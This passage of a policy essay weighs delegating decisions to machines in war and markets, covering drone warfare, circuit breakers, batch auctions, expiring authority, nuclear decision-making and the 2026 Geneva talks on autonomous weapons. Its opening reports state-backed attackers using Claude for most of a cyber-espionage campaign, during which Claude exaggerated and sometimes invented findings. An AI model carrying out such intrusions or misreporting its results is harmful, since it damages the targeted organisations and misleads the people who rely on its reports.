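The Pentagon's directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, where the incentive to delegate looks strongest. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. By the company's estimate, AI did 80–90% of the work, often faster than human hackers could have.

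In the game's terms, the attackers had a large prize to win and little to lose from an accident. An AI system can target many organisations at once, and a failed attempt kills nobody on the attackers' side. On a battlefield, by contrast, a mistake may bring immediate retaliation.

Even so, people chose the organisations to attack and approved the most important steps, such as moving from one stage to the next. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so someone had to check the results. The attackers delegated the labour but kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them.

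The defenders worked at a human pace at first. Over about ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. But the attackers' automation did lead the defenders to automate. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amount of evidence, and it recommended that other defenders adopt AI.

Automated defence need not make matters worse in the way automated attack does. If Alice's system blocks intruders on her own network, it reduces what Bob can gain by attacking and adds little to the harm he suffers from accidents. The danger returns if her system also strikes back at whichever computer seems responsible, since that computer may belong to a hospital Bob's delegate has broken into.

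### Where people kept control, and where speed did not pay

Drone warfare in Ukraine suggests that rivalry does not always force people out of the loop quickly. Both sides have been fighting for survival and jamming each other's signals for years, yet until recently both armies used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after a pilot had selected the target.

They have also worked to keep pilots connected. Some drones trail a long fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and may snag or break, but it lets a human steer all the way to the target. Commanders probably accepted these drawbacks because pilots hit more targets than the available software did, rather than because they had moral objections to machines that kill. This still counts against the idea that rivalry always favours handing control to machines,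 since rivals will have reason to keep humans in control for as long as people improve the results enough. The tests in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea suggest that pilots' advantage over software may be shrinking.

American commanders have also been more cautious than their political leadership. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Pentagon's Battlefield AI Dispute Pits Hegseth Against Military Commanders on Human Control* (2026), which draws on Associated Press reporting, describes a public split between Hegseth and senior officers over how much human control lethal AI systems need. The officers would have to fight with these weapons, so they have strong reason to care about losing to a faster enemy.

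Speed also didn't help in some of the cases described earlier. The seller that rushed in the 2010 market crash drove down the price of the contracts it was selling, and at Minab haste may have helped leave an old error uncorrected. In cases like these, *s* is small or negative, and a side that keeps people in charge gives up little. But speed can decide the result against an incoming missile, or among traders who profit by reaching an order first.

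### Whether leaders are forced or persuaded

A leader who believes the prize is large will delegate just as readily if that belief is wrong. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that perceived threats and talk of a race may encourage the use of AI in war. On this view, leaders often adopt it before an enemy forces them to.

They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. A general who lets a drone choose between two propane tanks can still call off the campaign. By this standard, rivalry has so far led people to give up mostly low-level decisions. The loss becomes more serious when leaders can no longer change the goal, as with a threat that nobody can withdraw.

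The invitation argument is hard to test, because leaders say they have no choice whether the threat they face is real or imagined. The evidence here partly supports it. Jamming and attacks on pilots are real pressures that would exist whatever anyone said about a race. The American push is harder to explain by necessity alone, since no enemy's autonomous weapons were defeating the United States.

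Hegseth supported his case for the new command by comparing it to Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, and he named the project behind the command after the battle. Vincent points out that Hegseth did not mention that France went on to win the war.

Mistaken beliefs can spread from one side to the other, because Bob may take Alice's investment in autonomous weapons as proof that they are decisive. But he doesn't have to copy her if she is mistaken. Suppose the prize for speed is really only 1 and the loss from accidents is still 2. If Alice delegates anyway, Bob gets −3 by keeping people in charge and −4 by delegating too.

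## Limits on how fast and how far automated systems may act

Stock exchanges have restricted fast trading for decades, so they have the longest record of how limits on automated systems perform. Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to catch up. A more ambitious reform would make speed less valuable, which means reducing *s* in the delegation game.

### Pauses and price bands

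US exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in one day. According to the SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, all share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies.

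Individual shares also have price bands. The exchanges' computers track a share's average price over the previous five minutes and block any trade too far above or below it. For most large companies the band is 5%, so a share that has averaged $100 cannot trade below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

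Stock exchanges needed several attempts to find suitable thresholds for halting the whole market, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges advised by trading firms. In October 1997 a circuit breaker stopped trading when the Dow was down only 4.54%, a decline it had reached on 11 other days since 1945. Prices kept falling after the pause, and a second breaker closed the market for the day. The exchanges decided that the triggers were too low and raised the lowest to 10%. In the crash of May 2010 the Dow fell about 9%, so the market-wide breaker did not trigger. The exchanges then lowered that threshold to 7%.

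That trigger stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time and that volatility subsided after they reopened. Its members were judging their own system, and volatility might have subsided without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after each reopening but that the halts brought in buyers for the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market.

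### August 24, 2015

Breakers performed much worse on the morning of August 24, 2015, when US prices plunged at the opening after a sell-off in Asia. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80% of the halts involved exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves.

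Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of many of those shares, so traders could not be sure what the funds were worth. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the halts to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of traders willing to take the other side.

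The halts were a symptom at first, but they also made it harder for prices to recover, because nobody could trade a halted fund back to a sensible price. Some funds halted again within a minute of reopening.

Exchanges also had different rules for restarting trading. Some returned waiting orders to brokers, while others held them. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a commentary from the fund industry's trade body, argues that this lack of coordination may have added to the day's volatility. In January 2017 the SEC approved a common procedure (Federal Register, 2017), and other exchanges now wait for a share's main exchange to reopen trading in it.

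Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker never tripped. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary by SEC staff, gives the likely reason. The index was still using Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not yet opened. So a breaker can fail because its trigger relies on old data, even without deliberate deception.

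A later study, Moise (2023), *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, is more favourable to pauses in single shares. It found that more than three quarters of the halts in early 2020 preceded a price reversal. This suggests that prices had moved because buyers or sellers were briefly missing, which is when a pause should help most. But trading also became more expensive on days with halts, and the halts may have contributed to this.

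### Whether a halt makes people rush

An approaching trading halt can cause panic. Investors who fear being unable to sell during one may sell beforehand, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt and frightens others into selling. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived the effect from a mathematical model and then looked for it in trading data. They used S&P 500 futures prices from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market neared a trigger, trading and price volatility increased at an accelerating rate. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker with a 5% threshold. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

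Evidence from March 2020 suggests otherwise. On one day the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and rebounded before reaching the 7% threshold for a halt. On other days it fell further after a halt but never reached the next threshold, 13%. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that traders avoided aggressive trading just before the halts. But four halts are a small sample, and the federation represents exchanges. Chen's data are not decisive either, because volatility tends to rise in any steep fall, with or without a circuit breaker. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (2020), Sifat and Mohamad found the dispute unresolved.

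Rivals in a war might have a stronger reason to rush. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that all drones must freeze once 20 are lost. At 18 losses, each has a reason to send all their remaining drones at once, especially if they expect the positions held at the freeze to affect the peace settlement.

The trigger's design could weaken that motive. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should set thresholds wide enough for normal volatility and look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a trigger based on volatility produces a weaker magnet effect than one based on price level. A comparable trigger for the drones would respond to the rate of losses, so that neither side could track how close losses were to a known total.

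### Removing the prize for speed

A pause does not remove the reason to race, because the fastest trader still wins when the market reopens. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the race arises because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so even a tiny lead decides who gets a trade.

Suppose Carol is offering to sell a share for $10.00 when public news makes it worth $10.10. Alice and Bob both try to buy it, and Alice's order arrives one microsecond (a millionth of a second) before Bob's. Alice gains 10 cents and Bob gets nothing. Carol will try to withdraw her offer, but if ten equally fast firms are racing, including hers, another firm will beat her nine times out of ten. Budish (2023) points out in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* that firms like Carol's pass this loss on to ordinary investors through worse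 prices.

The race is also expensive. In 2010 a company spent $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster technology soon made the cable obsolete. According to Budish, these investments do not eliminate the profits that firms are racing for, so firms have to keep spending to keep up.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in an auction with a single price. Alice's microsecond then matters only if her order just makes it into one auction and Bob's just misses it. The chance of that is

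speed advantage ÷ length of the interval

A tenth of a second contains 100,000 microseconds, so the chance is one in 100,000. Otherwise both orders enter the same auction, and Alice and Bob bid against each other until the price is close to $10.10. Most of the gain then goes to Carol, unless she has already used the extra time to withdraw her offer. Alice's lead was worth 10 cents under the old rules and is now worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

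*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures races between traders using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages include orders that arrived too late, which are needed to measure a race but are missing from ordinary trading records. Each of the 100 largest companies' shares had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds.

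The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them. Extrapolating from one exchange in 2015, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in the world's share markets. They also estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

Exchanges have mostly tried milder reforms, known as speed bumps. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. An equal delay would not change who arrives first, but IEX uses the time to update the prices of certain waiting orders, which protects them from faster traders. In 2019 another exchange, Cboe EDGA, proposed to delay only orders that accept an existing offer, so that someone like Carol could withdraw her offer in time. The SEC rejected the plan. Taiwan's stock exchange moved away from batching in 2020, replacing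 auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. Exchanges sell fast data feeds and space beside their computers, so some would lose income if speed stopped mattering.

Batch auctions cannot work in a war, because nobody collects both sides' moves and processes them together. But Alice can reduce the advantage of acting fast by making her forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack. If Bob could destroy 80% of her drones by striking first, she would feel pressure to launch them at the first warning. If shelters and spare launch sites cut that to 10%, she could take ten minutes to check whether the warning was real.

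### Limits on time, area, targets and number

Limits on individual weapons apply before anything goes wrong. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, how long and over what area they may operate, and the scale of their use. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

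Limits on time and number cap the damage a fault can do before anyone corrects it. In the earlier example, Alice's hundred drones each fire six times a minute and she needs five minutes to stop them. The largest possible number of mistaken shots is the smaller of

*n* × *r* × *T* and *Q*

where *n* is the number of drones, *r* is each drone's rate of fire, *T* is the correction delay or the time limit, whichever is shorter, and *Q* is the total number of shots allowed.

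| Limit on the drones | Most mistaken shots |
|---|---|
| None | 3,000 |
| Two minutes of firing | 1,200 |
| Three shots per drone | 300 |
| 50 shots for the whole fleet | 50 |

A time limit also keeps a weapon from acting on old information. If Alice knows at noon that no ferry will pass before 12:20, she can safely let her drones guard the channel until 12:15. If that permission were still in force at one o'clock, the drones could attack a ferry and kill the people aboard.

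Limits on area and target type mainly help Alice understand what is happening, which shortens the correction delay. She can learn what is in one square kilometre of sea more easily than what is in a hundred. If her weapons are allowed to attack only incoming missiles, she knows which mistake to watch for. They might still mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot batteries did in Iraq.

A limit on the number of shots works even when Alice has lost all contact with her drones, but it has to cover the whole fleet. If each drone may fire once, she can still start a hundred fights by launching a hundred drones. Drones that share a quota in flight need communications that Bob can jam, so dividing the shots among them before launch is safer. Bob can also exhaust a quota by sending more targets than Alice has shots, so quotas suit attack better than defence.

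An individual attack can stay within all of these limits and still be wrong. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had one destination, a short list of target types and a single explosive charge.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, shows why a weapon may need several limits at once. Its makers programmed it to stop spreading after a set date and to infect no more than three computers from each USB stick. Its destructive code ran only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. The limits on spreading worked badly, and the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010. But because of the limit on targets, nearly all of those infections did no physical damage.

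The US directive on autonomous weapons already includes some of these ideas. Its 2023 version requires weapons to complete attacks within the time frame and area their commanders intend. But it lets commanders choose both, so a permission could last ten seconds or ten days. President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive, which could change even these requirements.

### Authority that runs out

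A stop button works only if somebody presses it, so drones keep fighting if their operator is confused, cut off or dead. The operator can instead give them authority to fight that expires unless a human renews it, so that they stop by default.

In 1907, states agreed to limit what a simple automatic weapon could do after people lost control of it. A Hague convention banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. In the Soviet Dead Hand system, by contrast, losing contact with the leadership helped to release the authority to launch.

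Short permissions limit the harm but take more work. The number of reviewers Alice needs is

number of drones × time per renewal ÷ length of each permission

If a commander has 100 drones, each permission to act lasts ten minutes and each renewal takes a minute, she needs ten people reviewing at all times. With one-hour permissions she needs only two, but a drone could then act for an hour on a decision that went out of date after five minutes.

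Renewal can also become a habit. An operator who has renewed a permission 200 times without trouble will probably renew it again without checking, which is a form of automation bias. The system could help by first showing her what the drones have attacked and what has changed in the area since the last renewal.

Jamming is a harder problem. If Bob blocks the radio link, Alice can't renew her drones' permissions, and the drones are disarmed when those permissions expire. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they work without a link, and permissions that expire give up some of that advantage. Alice could set different time limits for different tasks, so that a drone loses permission to attack after ten minutes but can keep watching the harbour or shooting down missiles for several hours.

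### Stopping a fight that has no exchange

A financial exchange can halt all its traders, but nobody can stop both sides in a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build a similar circuit breaker into every side's systems. It would be triggered by an "escalation metric" based on signs such as a growing number of combatants, new fronts and new types of weapon. Once the metric crossed a threshold, all sides' systems would pause or scale back attacks but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening.

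The center accepts that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying below the threshold, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. Alice and Bob would also have to calculate the metric from information they try to hide from each other.

Even partners find it hard to all stop at the same moment. During the trading halts of March 2020, the exchanges were already on a shared telephone line when prices reached the trigger. But the main futures exchange had to halt trading manually, and did so about a minute after the share markets. Traders exchanged around 4,400 contracts in between. In a conflict, a one-minute delay could let a hundred of Alice's drones fire 600 shots.

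If only one side halts its automated systems, the other can attack it for as long as the halt lasts. The most practical alternatives let a side slow down without becoming defenceless.

One limit is to automate only defence, since shooting down an enemy's missile gives them much less reason to retaliate than bombing the base that launched it. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre says that weapons that act too fast for human approval have so far all been defensive, such as systems that intercept rockets, and that a supervisor can stop them. The 2023 US directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review if they protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks.

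Defensive weapons can sometimes help an attack. A long-range interceptor that protects Alice's harbour might also shoot down aircraft over Bob's, and very good defences could make it safer for her to attack him. Short-range interceptors raise fewer of these problems because they cannot reach his side of the island.

Alice could also let her drones attack in ordinary conditions but restrict them to self-protection once the fighting passes a threshold. In Richardson's model, this restriction can stop the escalation even if Bob changes nothing.

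The rule protects her only while her defences last. If she has enough interceptors for 40 minutes and needs ten minutes to understand the situation, the rule gives her enough time. If Bob can exhaust them in five minutes, she will have to choose between firing back before she understands the situation and accepting the losses.

A pause that both sides can observe could end the exchange sooner. Alice might pull her drones back from a line for one minute and see whether Bob does the same. If he does, she extends the pause to five minutes. If he doesn't, she has risked one minute instead of fifteen. This works best with weapons that are easy to see, and less well in a cyber conflict, where it is hard to tell whether an intruder has stopped or is hiding.

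The two sides would also need to agree on how the pause ends. The trouble on August 24 came partly from restarting without a common plan. If Alice's drones take off again two minutes before Bob expects them to, he may think she is attacking.

### Triggering a halt on purpose

An enemy could exploit a breaker. If Alice's attack drones stop after 20 losses, Bob might send cheap decoys to destroy 20 of them and then move his troops while the rest are grounded. He could also feed her sensors false signs of escalation to trigger a halt, or keep his attacks just small enough to avoid one.

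Stock exchanges have considered a milder version of this problem. The working group preferred basing the market-wide trigger on an index of 500 shares because a brief imbalance of orders can distort the price of any single fund or futures contract. Alice could likewise require several independent signs, such as radar tracks, reports from people on the coast and damage she can confirm. This would make it harder for Bob to cause a false halt, but it would also delay a real one.

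What happens during the halt matters at least as much. Bob has a strong reason to trip the breaker if everything stops, but if her defences and sensors keep working, tripping it gains him only a few minutes of safety from counterattack.

Alice still loses something during those minutes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a runaway battle in which she would lose 1,000, and the breaker would prevent it. The breaker then saves her an average of 50 a year. If Bob can trip it five times a year and she loses 2 in each false halt, she loses 10 a year and should keep the breaker. If she loses 20 in each false halt, she loses 100 a year and would be better off without it.

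## Decisions reserved for people, and agreements between rivals

A circuit breaker gives people time, but someone still has to choose which decisions need it. Reserving a decision means settling in advance that only a human may make it, even if a machine might choose better. Alice could let her drones shoot down missiles on their own but leave any decision to attack Bob's side of the island to a person. States have taken this idea furthest with nuclear weapons, where one mistaken order could kill millions of people.

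### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the warnings. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on September 1, killing all 269 people aboard. The computers rated the warning highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

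He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He put the odds that the launches were real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

Petrov had more reason to doubt the alarm than even odds suggest, because surprise attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 on any day, and a warning system detects nearly every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will report about one real attack and 100 false ones, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If an equally good radar, working independently, also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 90%. If the radar should have detected them but did not, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

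Petrov's case is the best-known argument for keeping a person in charge of nuclear decisions. He used knowledge about the purpose of a first strike, which the satellite system lacked. But he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have caught the mistake themselves. He also thought that his colleagues, who unlike him were soldiers by training, would have reported the alarm as real. Reserving a decision for people doesn't guarantee that they will question a machine's warning.

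The Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which entered service in about 1985, somewhat reduced human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The officers in its bunker would formally have made the last decision, but with no leaders to consult and little means of learning what had happened, they would have been less able than Petrov to question the machine.

There is also a case for Dead Hand. Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009 that Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, believed it was meant to restrain leaders in a crisis. Leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate may launch at once, but if they know retaliation is certain, they can wait to see whether a warning is real. On that account, automating the last step protected human judgement at an earlier one, at the risk that the system would one day be wrong when no leader was alive or reachable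 to correct it.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

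The US Congress stated as policy in its defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decisions. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy, which concerns carrying out an order more than deciding to give one.

The differences in wording matter because AI can shape a decision before anyone makes it. The 2022 promise covers the information a leader receives, but the Biden–Xi statement mentions only the decision. A system could filter the sensor data, estimate the chance that an attack is real and draft the possible responses without breaking the Biden–Xi promise. Suppose it cuts 30 options to three and a president has six minutes to choose. The president still makes the final choice, but waiting may have been one of the 27 options the system removed.

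A system that merges several warnings into one confident assessment could also hide the kind of discrepancy between sources that Petrov relied on. If a satellite detects missiles but radar does not, a leader needs to know that. Governments that reserve the decision for people could also require briefings to show each source separately and always include the option of waiting.

The promises also don't cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. People piloted those drones, but an autonomous drone could attack such a bomber, or a missile submarine, without anyone having made a nuclear decision. The side that lost the bomber or submarine might have to decide within minutes whether a nuclear attack had begun.

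### The Geneva talks

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and states can add protocols to it on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. The parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

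In 2023 they gave a group of government experts a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it at each session. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

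The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article based on the official documents, gives the fullest account of the report and the conference that followed. The report calls for a responsible chain of human command, limits on targets, duration and area, ways to stop a weapon where feasible, and measures against automation bias. It also states that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

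Its definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators of a drone that killed three people chose a gas station and let the drone choose a tank there. A government could argue that this exclusion applies because the gas station was the specific target.

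The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the report mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. The report left out bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict, although the second ban had wide support. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the text understated the group's progress, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

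The next step was a review conference in Geneva from November 16, 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested allowing two years, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States wanted a non-binding text.

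| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

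Counts of support for a treaty depend on what is being asked. On October 29, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument. According to the legal news site Jurist, the group recorded 98 states halfway through the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

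These majorities could not override other states' objections. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of closed negotiations. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

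Under the final mandate, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. They will also consider whether those laws need further development. Their 2028 report is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session begins on March 1, 2027.

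Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The claim has some basis, because the experts previously had to list elements of an instrument and must now write it. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking while the weapons "enable atrocities", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

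### The case for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that states wrote the laws of war for human decisions, and that those laws don't settle when a machine may choose a target. They want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC warned that weapons technology was developing at "record speed" and that a race towards autonomy had already begun, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The seven states answered the objection that important questions remain open by saying that negotiators could settle them while drafting the protocol.

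The United States argues that a non-binding text is easier to revise than a treaty as technology and military practice change, and that states can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also holds that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia maintains that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests.

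A more practical difficulty is that a protocol binds only the states that join it. In 2024 Japan's government called for effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and stressed that countries with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 points out that if Russia, China and the United States stayed out, Japan would accept limits that did not apply to its neighbours' weapons.

The American argument about flexibility is weaker when the aim is to restrain rivals in a crisis. If a state can revise its limits whenever it likes, its rival can't count on them in a crisis and may loosen its own first. A treaty that the state can leave only after a year's notice gives the rival more reassurance. Still, a voluntary text that the major powers followed would probably restrain more weapons than a strict treaty that none of them joined.

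Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in 1997, after the same consensus rule had frustrated them, and most of the world's states eventually joined their treaty. But Russia, China and the United States never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty made without the major powers can change what many armies do, but it may lose members that feel threatened by countries outside it.

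### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would gain more from a direct agreement than from a treaty that neither joins. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

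An agreement of the kind Bessent described would cover far more than the Biden–Xi statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But without a text, officers on either side can't tell what it requires. A human is "involved" whether she approves each target or launches a hundred drones and has no further contact with them. Both governments could believe they were keeping the promise while following very different rules.

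### Rules for machines that meet

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement to govern encounters between autonomous systems. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft.

The 1972 agreement restricted how the two navies behaved at sea, but not their size or armament. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Each side warned of exercises that might endanger others, and naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. In 1985 John Lehman, then the US Navy secretary, said that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s. But the agreement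 could not prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest at their route.

Horowitz and Scharre's version would set rules of behaviour and signals for autonomous ships and aircraft, and give officials a way to sort out incidents. On the island, Alice and Bob might agree that no drone may come within 500 metres of the other side's drones. A drone that came under fire would withdraw and report, unless people were in danger. Each drone could broadcast a standard signal to show that it had nobody aboard and was on patrol.

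In Richardson's model, such rules work by making each side react less strongly. In the earlier example, both sides reacted at a rate of 3 per hour and calmed down at a rate of 2, so hostility doubled every 42 minutes. If the rules halved both reaction rates, hostility would halve about every 83 minutes. Nobody would have to intervene during the encounter, because the limits would already be built into the software.

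The agreement would also address the weakness of relying on one side's prior intent, because Alice and Bob would have considered together what their two sets of orders would do. But it requires them to reveal something about how their drones behave. If Bob knows that Alice's drones always withdraw under fire, he can drive them out of the harbour with a few shots. They could limit this danger by publishing rules only for peacetime encounters, and by treating repeated "accidents" in the same place as deliberate.

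### Whether a hotline helps when events take seconds

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. It suited crises that lasted for days, but it would be far too slow for a fight between drones. If one side needs 15 minutes to reach the other, a battle that doubles in size every hour grows by 19% before they speak, while one that doubles every two minutes grows to about 180 times its original size.

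A call can still help before fighting starts, by explaining that an alarming movement is an exercise, and after the first exchange of fire. Suppose Alice's drones sink Bob's ferry in 40 seconds and then run out of shots. That is too short for a hotline call to save the ferry, but Bob may take an hour to decide whether to retaliate. In that time Alice can tell him the attack was a fault, ground her other drones and offer to help with the rescue. Physical conflict will often have such gaps, because weapons run out and leaders have to consult.

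A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Governments sometimes refuse contact to show displeasure, which closes the channel when it is most useful. The 1972 agreement partly avoided this by giving naval officers a routine way to discuss incidents.

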